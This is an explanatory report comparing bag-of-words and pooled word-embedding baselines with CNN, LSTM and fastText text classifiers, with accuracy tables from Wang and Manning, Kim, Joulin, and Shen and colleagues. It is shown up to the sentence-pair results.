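# Do simple bag-of-words baselines match deep neural text classifiers, and what do such comparisons show about claimed progress?

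## Bag-of-words classifiers and the neural models they are compared with

Text classification assigns a label to a piece of text, such as a subject for a news article, "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or a number of stars for a restaurant review. Most classifiers are built by supervised learning. People label a set of example texts by hand, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. Researchers then measure how often the classifier is right on texts held back from training.

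A bag-of-words model is one of the oldest and simplest text classifiers. It uses which words a text contains and how often each appears, but ignores their order. In the mid-2010s many researchers moved to neural networks that can use word order. These often did no better, or only slightly better, though their advantage had seemed obvious. *Baseline Needs More Love* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) tested classifiers built on pooled word vectors on 17 datasets, and in most cases they matched or beat convolutional and recurrent networks. In such comparisons, the simpler method is called the baseline, and researchers run it on the same task to judge a new method's score.

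### Topic, sentiment and sentence pairs

Topic classification labels a text by its subject. *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether "We need to raise tariffs" belongs under "economy" or "welfare". Sentiment classification labels a text by the writer's attitude. For example, "awful pizza and ridiculously overpriced", from a restaurant review quoted in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gets the label "negative". Sentence-pair tasks label how two texts relate. The best-known is natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a sentence with people "showing affection" follows from one in which they are "hugging one another".

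Word order should matter less for classifying topics than for classifying sentiment, and it probably matters most for sentence pairs. The word "tariffs" is nearly enough to identify the topic wherever it appears. Words such as "great" and "pathetic" are good clues to sentiment, but a "not" in the right place reverses their meaning. In sentence pairs, "the dog chased the cat" does not follow from "the cat chased the dog", although the words are the same. Length matters too, because a longer text contains more clues. In the datasets that Shen and colleagues used, a Yelp review averages 138 words and a Yahoo question-and-answer text 104, while the two sentences of a pair in SNLI, a large inference dataset, average 11 and 6.

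### Counting words

The simplest bag-of-words model starts from a list of counts. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a short film review in which "it" occurs six times, "I" five times, and "love" and "recommend" once each. The classifier's input is those numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. A linear classifier then holds one learned weight per word for each class and adds up:

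score(c) = b(c) + Σ θ(c, w) · x(w)

Here x(w) is the count of word w, θ(c, w) is the weight of that word for class c, b(c) is a constant for class c, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Logistic regression, linear support vector machines (SVMs) and the older naive Bayes method all have this form but compute the weights differently.

Raw counts favour words like "the", which are frequent everywhere and say little about any class. TF-IDF weighting (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this by replacing the count with

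x(w) = count(w) × log(N / df(w))

where N is the number of documents in the collection and df(w) is the number that contain w. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that occurs in all of them gets log(1) = 0 and drops out. A word that occurs in ten gets log(100), about 4.6 with natural logarithms, for each time it appears. Sometimes an even cruder change helps. For sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin note, it often pays to cut every count down to one, since whether a word occurs seems to matter more than how often.

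### Averaging word vectors

The other simple model replaces counts with word embeddings, which are learned vectors that represent words, typically with a few hundred numbers each. Methods such as GloVe learn them from large collections of text, and words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. To represent a text of L words, one takes the mean:

z = (1/L) Σ vᵢ

where vᵢ is the vector of the i-th word. The result has the same length whether the text is a sentence or a page, and it goes into a classifier. Combining many vectors into one like this is pooling. Besides the average, the common choice is max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension. Neither depends on the order of the words.

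If the classifier on top is linear, the whole model reduces to something very plain. Let u(c) be the vector of weights for class c. Then

score(c) = u(c) · z + b(c) = (1/L) Σ [u(c) · vᵢ + b(c)]

The expression in brackets depends only on one word and one class, so the model gives each word a score for each class and averages the scores of the words in the text. If the scores for the class "positive" are +2 for "great", −3 for "dull" and 0 for "cast" and "plot", then "great cast, dull plot" gets (2 + 0 − 3 + 0)/4 = −0.25. The score for "dull" is −3 whatever the other words are.

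fastText is a linear classifier on averaged word embeddings. Zolotov and Kung (2017) proved in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* that any such model with m classes has an exact equivalent whose word vectors have only m dimensions. The equivalent needs no further layer because averaging its word vectors gives the class scores directly. A small change to the final step reduces the number of dimensions to m − 1. For a ten-topic task, a table with ten numbers per word can therefore represent any linear classifier on averaged 300-dimensional embeddings.

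The embeddings can still be useful, because the theorem is about what a classifier can represent, and a classifier trained on limited data may never find the best table. If "dreadful" appears in no training review but its vector lies close to that of "awful", the averaged model gives it a sensible score, whereas a count model has no weight for it. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016), which introduced fastText, gives a related reason: a plain linear classifier shares no parameters among words or classes, which may hurt when some classes have very few examples. *Evaluation of Unsupervised Compositional Representations* (2018) points out that averaging also blurs the identity of individual words, and that words with little meaning can end up weighing more than the essential ones.

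### What extra layers add

A linear bag-of-words model cannot handle words that change each other's effect. For example, the reviews "good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. To classify "good" as positive and "not good" as negative, the model needs a negative weight for "not". To classify "bad" as negative and "not bad" as positive, it needs a positive weight for "not", so no set of weights classifies all four reviews correctly.

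A multilayer classifier on z has one or more hidden layers that each apply a non-linear function, so the effect of one part of the input can depend on another. The average of the vectors for "not" and "good" differs from the average for "not" and "bad", and the network can learn a different answer for each. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) used this design for the deep averaging network in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*. When Shen and colleagues replaced the multilayer classifier on their pooled vectors with a linear one, accuracy fell by 0.35 points on Yahoo topics and 0.10 on Yelp reviews.

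The extra layers can detect that certain words occur together, but they cannot recover the order of the words, because z no longer contains it. "The food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" have the same average, so the network classifies them the same way.

### "Not really good" and "really not good"

Shen and colleagues use a subtler pair of phrases. Both "not really good" and "really not good" are negative, the latter more strongly. For each of them the averaged vector is

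z = (v(not) + v(really) + v(good)) / 3

and since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the two vectors are identical, number for number. So are the word counts, the TF-IDF weights and the max-pooled vectors. More training data or a bigger classifier on top makes no difference.

Counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, does separate them. With bigrams (n = 2) the features are these:

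| Feature | "not really good" | "really not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | not, really, good | not, really, good |
| Bigrams | "not really", "really good" | "really not", "not good" |

"Really not good" and "not really good" share no bigram, so a linear classifier that uses bigrams can give "not good" a strongly negative weight and mark the first phrase as harsher. Bigrams are still coarse, because "not really good" contains "really good", which is praise in most reviews. The classifier gets that phrase right only if the negative weight of "not really" outweighs the positive weight of "really good".

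Whether any of this affects a score also depends on the labels. Confusing the two phrases doesn't lower a model's score for sorting reviews into positive and negative, because both phrases are negative, but it may well lower the score for predicting one to five stars.

A bag-of-n-grams model is not strictly a bag-of-words model, because it keeps local word order, but it is nearly as simple. It ignores where in the text each n-gram occurs. It also has many more possible features. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million different bigrams, most of which never occur in training. Joulin and colleagues limit the number of features with a hashing function that assigns each bigram to one of 10 million slots, so some bigrams share a weight.

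### Neural models that can use word order

A convolutional network (CNN) applies learned filters to short windows of consecutive words. A filter of width three computes one number from the three word vectors in its window. Each position in the window has its own weights, so "not really good" and "really not good" give different results. Max-pooling then keeps each filter's largest output over the whole text. A network with a single such layer therefore uses word order within the window but, like a bag of n-grams, ignores order beyond it. Its advantage over counting n-grams is that similar phrases have similar vectors, so a filter that responds to "not very good" will probably also respond to "not really good".

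A recurrent network processes words one at a time, computing a new state at each position t from the current word vector and the previous state, hₜ = f(vₜ, hₜ₋₁). The usual version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has gates, which are learned functions that control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new word to add. In principle the final state can depend on the order of the entire text, so a "however" in the first line could change the effect of a word in the last.

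Attention is a weighted average with learned weights. Instead of weighting every word by 1/L, the network computes a weight for each one, so "terrible" can count for more than "the". If each weight depends only on the word's own vector, the result is the same for any word order. When researchers put attention on top of an LSTM, the LSTM's states carry the information about word order.

Self-attention builds a new vector for each word out of all the words of the same text, again with learned weights, so the vector for "good" changes if "not" appears anywhere in the text. Self-attention alone does not take the position of "not" into account, so the Transformer, a network design that consists mainly of self-attention layers, also receives information about word positions. Transformers are the basis of pre-trained models such as BERT, which developers first train on large amounts of unlabelled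 text and then adapt, or fine-tune, to a task. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, Galke, Diera and colleagues (2022) note the drawback that the computation self-attention requires grows with the square of the text's length.

Shen and colleagues give the computational requirements of the step that turns word vectors into a text vector in the older designs. In their notation, K is the length of a word vector, d is the length of the text vector, n is the filter width, and L is the number of words.

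| Model | Learned weights | Operations | Steps that must run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | n · K · d | O(n · L · K · d) | O(1) |
| LSTM | 4 · d · (K + d) | O(L · d² + L · K · d) | O(L) |
| Pooling | 0 | O(L · K) | O(1) |

With K and d both 300, a filter width of three and a text of 100 words, the CNN has 270,000 weights and the LSTM 720,000. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 27 million operations for the CNN, 18 million for the LSTM and 30,000 for pooling. The LSTM also has to process the 100 words in order, which graphics processors are bad at speeding up.

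The zero for pooling leaves out the word embeddings and the final classifier, which contain everything a pooling model learns. For a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the embeddings alone come to nine million parameters in any of the three models.

### Accuracy, micro-F1 and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. It is a good measure when the classes are about equally large, as they are in the benchmark suite that Xiang Zhang and colleagues released in 2015, which many of these comparisons use. With unequal classes it can mislead badly. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company looking for tweets about its pies, with 100 such tweets in a million. A classifier that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

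F1 is computed for one class at a time. Precision is the share of texts assigned to a class that belong to it. Recall is the share of texts in the class that the classifier found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a class with ten texts counts as much as one with ten thousand. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes and computes a single F1 from the totals.

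When every text has exactly one label and the classifier predicts exactly one, micro-F1 equals accuracy. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that each mistake counts once as a false positive for the predicted class and once as a false negative for the correct class. Pooled precision and recall therefore both equal the share of correct predictions.

Macro-F1 can differ considerably from accuracy. Jurafsky and Martin give counts for 367 emails that a system sorts into urgent, normal and spam. It gets 268 right, for an accuracy of 73%. The F1 scores are 0.83 for spam, 0.56 for normal mail and 0.46 for the 16 urgent messages, for a macro-F1 of 0.61. Improving only on urgent mail would barely raise accuracy but could raise macro-F1 a good deal, so two classifiers can have the same accuracy but different macro-F1 scores.

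Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found two different formulas in use as "macro-F1". One averages the class F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall across classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results agree to within half a percentage point on the email example, but in extreme cases they can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone comparing a baseline's macro-F1 from one paper with a neural model's from another should check that both papers used the same formula.

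### What a baseline can test

Suppose a new network with an attention layer scores two points above the previous best, and its designers credit the attention. They probably also used newer embeddings, cleaned the text differently and spent longer tuning the settings, and any of these could be responsible. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes this as a common failing. Authors propose many changes at once without removing them one by one, and sometimes a single change accounts for the whole improvement. A baseline can test whether the attention caused the gain if it replaces the attention with averaging and keeps everything else the same, including the embeddings, the final classifier and the tuning effort. If most of the two-point gain remains, the attention was not responsible for it.

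A baseline can also test the benchmark. When a model that cannot use word order does as well as several that can, the most likely explanation is that word order matters little on the benchmark, though the bigger models may have had too little data or tuning to use what they can represent. Researchers can check this with a shuffle test, scrambling the words of the training or test texts and measuring how far the score of an order-sensitive model drops. If it barely drops, the benchmark is a poor place to demonstrate a better treatment of word order. In 2016, Joulin and colleagues similarly doubted that simple tasks like sentiment analysis were the right ones for evaluating deep networks.

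Whether the gain in accuracy is worth the cost depends on the application. For a service that sorts a million emails a day, half a point of accuracy means 5,000 fewer mistakes daily, which may justify a good deal of hardware. For someone sorting a few thousand survey responses once, it means some fifteen or twenty fewer mistakes, and a linear classifier on a laptop will do. Training time, the delay per text and upkeep also matter, and Galke and colleagues observe that companies often prefer simple models because they are cheaper to run and maintain. Weighing the gain against the cost requires the baseline's score, because the gain should be measured from the cheapest method that works.

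## 2012 to 2016: Early neural classifiers and the first simple rivals

In the early 2010s, researchers who proposed a new text classifier often compared it with naive Bayes or a linear SVM. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, showed that the performance of these baselines depended heavily on the variant chosen, and that the better variants beat many recently published methods. They also introduced a new linear classifier, NBSVM, and several later neural papers listed its scores beside their own.

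### Naive Bayes ratios inside an SVM

NBSVM's features are words and bigrams, each marked as present or absent. For every feature, let p be the number of positive training texts that contain it, plus one, and let q be the same for negative texts. P and Q are the sums of p and q over all features. The log-count ratio is

r = log[(p / P) / (q / Q)]

Suppose "not good" occurs in one positive review and nine negative ones, so p = 2 and q = 10. If P and Q are equal, r = log 0.2, or about −1.6. A word equally common in both classes has r = 0. Adding one to each count keeps r finite when a feature never occurs in one of the classes.

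Naive Bayes adds up the ratios of the features in a text. An SVM learns all its weights together so as to separate the two classes. Wang and Manning found that naive Bayes usually did better on snippets of a sentence or less and the SVM on full-length reviews, so they combined them. They gave the SVM r as the value of a feature instead of 1, then moved each learned weight w towards w̄, the average size of all the weights:

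w′ = (1 − β) · w̄ + β · w

With β = 0, every feature has the same weight, and the score is again the naive Bayes sum, up to a constant factor. Wang and Manning used β = 0.25, which keeps the classifier close to naive Bayes except where the SVM gives a feature an unusual weight.

NBSVM correctly classified 79.4% of one-sentence film reviews, compared with 77.7% for a recursive autoencoder, a neural network pre-trained on Wikipedia, and 77.3% for a model built on parse trees. Differences above 0.8 points were statistically significant on this dataset. On IMDB, a set of 50,000 full-length film reviews, NBSVM scored 91.2%, two points more than the best earlier result in the comparison. Adding bigrams raised its IMDB score by nearly three points, but slightly lowered its accuracy on three topic tasks that required telling pairs of newsgroups apart.

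### Kim's CNN and its word vectors

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, trained a CNN with a single convolutional layer of 300 filters, 100 each for windows of three, four and five words. Kim tested it on seven short-text datasets, none with more than 12,000 labelled sentences, and beat the best published score on four.

Kim's CNN correctly classified 81.5% of the film-review sentences that Wang and Manning had used, two points more than NBSVM. It beat NBSVM by about three points on customer reviews and on a set of opinion phrases, and matched it at distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones.

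But Kim's network started from word2vec embeddings that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. When Kim started the same network from random vectors, it scored 76.1% on the film reviews and trailed NBSVM by two to nearly four points on all four datasets that both were tested on. NBSVM learned only from a few thousand labelled sentences, so the CNN's lead depended on extra training data.

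A fairer test also gives the linear model word vectors. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wallace (2015) trained an SVM on words, bigrams and the average word2vec vector of each sentence. Kim's CNN design still beat it by 1.5 to 4.2 points on seven of nine datasets, and they were about level on the other two. The convolutional layer therefore probably helped on short sentences, although some of the gain may have come from the CNN adjusting its word vectors during training, which the SVM could not do.

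Zhang and Wallace also measured how much a CNN's accuracy varies by chance. They repeated the same cross-validation many times with the same settings and data splits. On customer reviews, the average accuracy ranged from 82.95% to 84.56% because of random starting weights and other randomness in training. Most papers of the time reported a single figure, so a one-point lead on such a dataset was weak evidence that one model was better.

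Results on IMDB were less clear. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014) reported an error of 7.42% for a method that learns a vector for each review, against 8.78% for a naive Bayes SVM (NBSVM). *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2014) reported 88.7% accuracy for learned sentence vectors and 86.6% for a recurrent network, both well below the 91.9% for NBSVM with trigrams.

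### Eight large datasets

In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) trained a CNN on characters instead of words. Its input was up to 1,014 characters of text, and it had six convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Such networks usually need a lot of data, and most public datasets were small, so the researchers built eight larger ones. They took labels from the sources, such as the star rating of a Yelp or Amazon review, the main category of a Yahoo question, or the news section given in an article's web address. One of the datasets, Sogou, was a collection of Chinese news that they transcribed into Latin letters.

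The baseline was a logistic regression trained on the TF-IDF weights of the 500,000 most frequent n-grams of up to five words. The last two columns give accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Classes | Training texts | Test texts | n-gram TF-IDF | Best character CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 | 92.36 | 90.49 |
| Sogou News | 5 | 450,000 | 60,000 | 97.19 | 95.12 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 560,000 | 70,000 | 98.69 | 98.45 |
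| Yelp, positive or negative | 2 | 560,000 | 38,000 | 95.44 | 95.12 |
| Yelp, stars | 5 | 650,000 | 50,000 | 54.80 | 62.05 |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 1,400,000 | 60,000 | 68.51 | 71.20 |
| Amazon, stars | 5 | 3,000,000 | 650,000 | 52.44 | 59.57 |
| Amazon, positive or negative | 2 | 3,600,000 | 400,000 | 91.54 | 95.07 |

The CNN column shows the best result on the test texts from up to eight versions, which favors the CNNs. Even with this advantage, they did worse than n-gram TF-IDF on the four smallest datasets, though they did better on the four largest. Zhang and colleagues concluded that n-gram TF-IDF remained a strong candidate up to several hundred thousand training texts, and that character CNNs started to do better only at several million.

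Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two Yelp tasks use reviews from the same website and have nearly the same number of training texts, yet n-grams beat the CNN by 0.3 points with two labels and lost by more than seven with five. On Yahoo, TF-IDF on single words reached 71.04%, almost exactly the CNN's score. It also beat n-gram TF-IDF on both star-rating tasks, by five points on Yelp. The n-gram model had phrases as well as words, so it should not have done worse, and it had probably overfitted. *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) had already argued that CNNs could use long n-grams where conventional methods failed.

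Zhang and colleagues included one baseline made from word embeddings, which they called bag-of-means. They trained word2vec on each dataset's training texts and grouped the resulting vectors into 5,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together. They then counted how many words of a text fell into each cluster and gave those counts to a logistic regression. This is a bag-of-words model with a coarser vocabulary, and despite its name it doesn't average a text's word vectors. The coarser vocabulary can reduce accuracy. Kim had noted that "good" and "bad" are close neighbours in word2vec, so they may well share a cluster, in which case the classifier treats them as the same word.

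Bag-of-means had the highest error of any model on all eight datasets, and Zhang and colleagues called it a misuse of word2vec. That was a fair description of their procedure, but the result is little evidence against averaging word vectors. Shen and colleagues did that in 2018 and got 73.1% accuracy on Yahoo, against 60.6% for bag-of-means.

### The deep averaging network

Many of the neural models for sentiment were recursive networks, which follow the grammar of a sentence. A parser arranges the words in a tree, and the network computes a vector at every node from the vectors below it. Older bag-of-words models lacked both the tree and the non-linear layers, and Iyyer and colleagues asked which of the two explained the recursive networks' success. Their deep averaging network uses no tree and instead averages pre-trained GloVe vectors, then passes the result through three non-linear layers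 of 300 units.

They also introduced word dropout. Each time a text is used in training, the program deletes each word with a probability of 0.3 and averages the rest, so the network trains on many versions of the same text. This sometimes deletes an important word, such as "horrible", but most words in a review are neutral. Word dropout added almost three points on a question-answering task and very little on sentiment.

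The main test was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences labeled both as wholes and phrase by phrase. Iyyer and colleagues timed one pass through the training data on a single CPU core.

| Model | Accuracy, five classes | Accuracy, two classes | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vectors, no hidden layers | 43.6 | 83.6 | 91 |
| Deep averaging network | 47.7 | 86.3 | 136 |
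| Recursive tensor network | 45.7 | 85.4 | not given |
| Deep recursive network | 49.8 | 86.6 | 431 |
| Tree-LSTM | 50.6 | 86.9 | not given |
| Kim's CNN | 47.4 | 88.1 | 2,452 |

The deep averaging network's hidden layers added 4.1 points of accuracy with five classes and 2.7 with two. On the two-class task, the network came close to the best tree network but still trailed Kim's CNN. With five classes, the Tree-LSTM led it by almost three points, so grammar may help to distinguish "negative" from "very negative". On IMDB's long reviews, the deep averaging network scored 89.4%, below NBSVM's 91.2%, so local word order was useful there and a linear model was enough to use it.

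The question-answering task was quiz bowl, a trivia contest in which players identify a person or event from a paragraph of clues. When trained only on history questions, the deep averaging network got 71.8% right and a recursive network called QANTA got 73.7%. When Iyyer and colleagues added sentences from Wikipedia to the training data, the averaging network rose to 77.1%, while QANTA rose only to 73.9%. They suggested that a tree-based model can't learn much from Wikipedia because its grammar differs too much from that of quiz questions ("Identify this British author who...").

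They also looked for sentences where ignoring word order should hurt accuracy, and collected 92 that contained both a negation and a "but". The deep averaging network got 53.3% of them right on the five-class scale and the deep recursive network 51.1%. On the 48 whose true label was positive, the recursive network got 41.7% right and the deep averaging network 37.5%, a difference of two sentences. Both models classified "the movie was not bad" as negative. Despite its hidden layers, the deep averaging network had mostly learned to treat "not" as a negative word.

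*When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?* (2015) compared tree networks with recurrent ones on five tasks. Trees helped when a model had to link distant words, as in extracting the relation between two nouns. On long texts with a single label each, the two kinds of network did not differ significantly.

### fastText

Joulin and colleagues tested fastText on the eight datasets of Zhang and colleagues, using words and hashed bigrams as features. The feature vectors have only ten dimensions and are not pre-trained. Zolotov and Kung's theorem implies that ten dimensions are enough for up to ten classes, which covers every dataset except DBpedia.

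Joulin and colleagues compared it with the character CNN, trained without the synonym replacement that Zhang and colleagues had used to enlarge some training sets, and with a 29-layer CNN from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues, 2016). The first three columns of figures give accuracy in percent, and the last two give the time for one epoch.

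| Dataset | Character CNN | 29-layer CNN | fastText, bigrams | 29-layer CNN, time | fastText, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 87.2 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 51 min | 1 s |
| Sogou News | 95.1 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 56 min | 7 s |
| DBpedia | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 1 h | 2 s |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 94.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 1 h 9 min | 3 s |
| Yelp, stars | 62.0 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 1 h 12 min | 4 s |
| Yahoo Answers | 71.2 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 2 h | 5 s |
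| Amazon, stars | 59.5 | 63.0 | 60.2 | 7 h | 9 s |
| Amazon, positive or negative | 94.5 | 95.7 | 94.6 | 7 h | 10 s |

fastText beat the character CNN on all eight, including the large datasets where CNNs had seemed to pull ahead. On Yelp stars it was nine points better than the n-gram TF-IDF classifier of 2015, although both are linear classifiers on n-grams. The difference must come from the choice of features and the way of training, so much of the CNN's earlier lead on the big datasets reflected a weak baseline. Bigrams mattered here: without them fastText got 60.4% on Yelp stars and 55.8% on Amazon stars.

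The 29-layer network kept an advantage over fastText on the three largest datasets, up to 2.8 points on Amazon stars, but it took much longer to train. Conneau and colleagues needed 10 to 15 epochs, which took about three to four days on a graphics processor for Amazon. fastText needed five epochs, which took less than a minute on an ordinary processor with 20 threads.

Joulin and colleagues also tested fastText on predicting the tags of photos from their titles and captions, with 312,116 possible tags. Its first guess was right 46.1% of the time after less than 14 minutes of training. Tagspace, an earlier model for the same purpose, reached 35.6% after five and a half hours.

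### Opinion in 2016

Averaging word embeddings still had a poor reputation. Conneau and colleagues wrote that it "usually performs badly" because it disregards word order. They expected progress from depth, as in computer vision, and their errors fell on nearly every dataset as they went from 9 to 29 layers. But they conceded that neural networks did not yet seem to beat older methods in language by the large margins seen in vision and speech. In their table of the best published results, n-gram models led on four of the eight datasets. Most of the rival scores that Joulin and colleagues reported came from the same eight datasets, but they drew a different lesson and questioned the tasks.

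These tests were too narrow to settle whether simple models matched deep ones. As Shen and colleagues later complained, each simple model had been tried on only one or two problems. The deep averaging network was tested on sentiment and quiz questions, and fastText on the suite of eight datasets and photo tags. Neither was tested on sentence pairs, where word order should matter most.

The comparisons also changed several things at once. fastText used words and bigrams while the main models it was compared with used characters, and Joulin and colleagues took most of those models' scores from earlier papers. Kim's CNN used pre-trained word vectors, which NBSVM lacked. Isolating the effect of architecture would require giving a pooling model, a CNN and an LSTM the same word vectors and tuning, and testing them on many kinds of task.

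## 2018: Shen and colleagues compare pooled word vectors with CNNs and LSTMs

Shen and colleagues set out to compare CNNs and LSTMs with classifiers that pool word vectors, which they called SWEMs (simple word-embedding models). They used 17 datasets: five of long documents, five of sentence pairs, five of short sentences, and two that require a label for every word. Pooling did well on most of them, but most of the rival scores came from earlier papers, and some were low.

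### Four ways to pool

Besides average pooling and max-pooling, Shen and colleagues tried two combinations of them. Concatenated pooling joins the average and max vectors end to end, so the text vector is twice as long. Hierarchical pooling averages the word vectors in every window of n consecutive words, then takes the maximum over all windows in each dimension.

A made-up example can show how the four differ. The word vectors are (−3, 0) for "not", (0, 3) for "really" and (3, 0) for "good".

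| Pooling | "not really good" | "really not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Max | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Concatenated | (0, 1, 3, 3) | (0, 1, 3, 3) |
| Hierarchical, windows of two | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) |

In the last row, the windows of the first phrase are "not really", which averages (−1.5, 1.5), and "really good", which averages (1.5, 1.5). The windows of the second are "really not", which also averages (−1.5, 1.5), and "not good", which averages (0, 0). Max-pooling also ignores "not" here, since "really good" gives (3, 3) too. Training can fix this by giving "not" a large value in some dimension.

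Hierarchical pooling's output can depend on word order, so it is not a bag-of-words model. It resembles a CNN whose filters all have fixed, equal weights. With windows of one word it becomes max-pooling, and with a single window as long as the text it becomes average pooling. It uses less information about word order than a CNN does, because averaging discards the order inside each window. With windows of three words, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" get identical vectors, because their windows contain the same sets of words.

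### Word vectors and tuning

All the SWEMs started from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. Shen and colleagues adapted these to each task either by updating them directly during training or by passing each one through a small trained layer, and kept whichever method did better on validation data. The classifier on top had a hidden layer of 100, 300, 500 or 1,000 units. They also chose among four learning rates, five batch sizes and three rates of dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Together, these choices give 480 possible combinations of settings for each model and dataset.

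### Long documents

The five long-document datasets come from Zhang and colleagues' suite. Yahoo, AG News and DBpedia involve classifying text by topic or type of thing, and the two Yelp tasks involve classifying sentiment. The figures are accuracy percentages. The LSTM and the word CNN are from Zhang and colleagues, and the 29-layer character CNN is from Conneau and colleagues.

| Model | Yahoo | AG News | DBpedia | Yelp, positive or negative | Yelp, stars |
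|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 70.84 | 86.06 | 98.55 | 94.74 | 58.17 |
| Word CNN | 70.94 | 91.45 | 98.28 | 95.11 | 59.48 |
| 29-layer CNN | 73.43 | 91.27 | 98.71 | 95.72 | 64.26 |
| fastText, bigrams | 72.3 | 92.5 | 98.6 | 95.7 | 63.9 |
| Average pooling | 73.14 | 91.71 | 98.42 | 93.59 | 60.66 |
| Max-pooling | 72.66 | 91.79 | 98.24 | 93.25 | 59.63 |
| Concatenated pooling | 73.53 | 92.66 | 98.57 | 93.76 | 61.11 |
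| Hierarchical pooling | 73.48 | 92.48 | 98.54 | 95.81 | 63.79 |

On Yahoo, concatenated pooling beat the 29-layer CNN by 0.10 percentage points, or 60 of the 60,000 test texts, which is effectively a tie. It trailed the CNN by almost two points at classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Hierarchical pooling closed that gap and most of the gap on star ratings, but it scored slightly below concatenated pooling on all three topic datasets. Local word order therefore seems to help in classifying sentiment but not topics.

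Shen and colleagues wrote that CNNs and LSTMs did better than pooling on sentiment. This was true for classifying reviews as positive or negative, but when predicting star ratings, concatenated pooling beat the word CNN by 1.6 points and the LSTM by 2.9. If word order matters for sentiment, a good LSTM should not lose to a bag of words by that much, so the LSTM score they copied was probably weak.

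Word order mattered much more on Sogou, the collection of Chinese news in Latin letters. Concatenated pooling reached 91.3% accuracy there, hierarchical pooling with windows of five tokens reached 96.2%, and the best CNN of Zhang and colleagues reached 95.6%. Shen and colleagues inferred that Chinese depends more on local word order than English does, but the transcription may be a better explanation. In a sample that Conneau and colleagues print, every syllable is a separate token, so "Beijing" becomes two. Many Chinese characters share a syllable, so a single syllable is often ambiguous, and windows of five may help by putting the words back together.

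The pooling models were also much smaller and faster. On Yahoo, concatenated pooling had 61,000 parameters apart from the word vectors, compared with 541,000 for a CNN and 1.8 million for an LSTM. It trained in 63 seconds, compared with 171 and 598. The 61,000 fits a classifier with 100 hidden units, which would need 60,000 weights for 600 inputs and another thousand for ten classes. By these counts, the pooling model had about a thirtieth of the LSTM's parameters and a ninth of the CNN's. Shen and colleagues report a tenth and a third, but those are the ratios of the training times. The project's code page, which Shen maintains, has scripts for only three of the 17 datasets (Yahoo, DBpedia and SNLI), and pooling did well on all three.

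The word vectors could also be very small. Starting from random vectors, concatenated pooling got 64.05% on Yahoo with three numbers per word, 72.62% with ten and 73.31% with 1,000. Zolotov and Kung's theorem makes this less surprising, although it does not strictly cover a model with max-pooling and a hidden layer. Separating Yahoo's ten topics evidently takes little more than ten dimensions. Starting from GloVe vectors instead added only about 0.2 points, probably because 1.4 million training texts are enough to learn good vectors from scratch.

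Max-pooling makes it easier to see which words such a model relies on. After the model was trained on Yahoo from random vectors, most values in its word vectors were close to zero, and the words with the largest values in a given dimension usually shared a topic. The top five words in one dimension included "nonmetal", "pka" and "quarks", although Yahoo has a label for science and none for chemistry. Many of these words were rare, such as "Win32", which occurred 276 times in the training set. A classifier that can identify a topic from a few such words gains little from knowing their order.

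### Sentence pairs

Sentence pairs should have been the hardest test for pooling. SNLI and MultiNLI are inference datasets, and MultiNLI covers more kinds of text. Quora and MSRP test whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. In WikiQA, the model ranks candidate answers to a question and is scored by mean average precision, which is higher when correct answers are near the top. The other figures are accuracy in percent.

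| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched genres | Quora | MSRP | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 82.1 | 65.0 | 79.60 | 69.9 | 0.6752 |
| LSTM | 80.6 | 66.9 | 82.58 | 70.6 | 0.6820 |
| Average pooling | 82.3 | 66.5 | 82.68 | 71.0 | 0.6808 |
| Max-pooling | 83.8 | 68.2 | 82.20 | 70.6 | 0.6613 |
| Concatenated pooling | 83.3 | 67.9 | 83.03 | 71.5 | 0.6788 |

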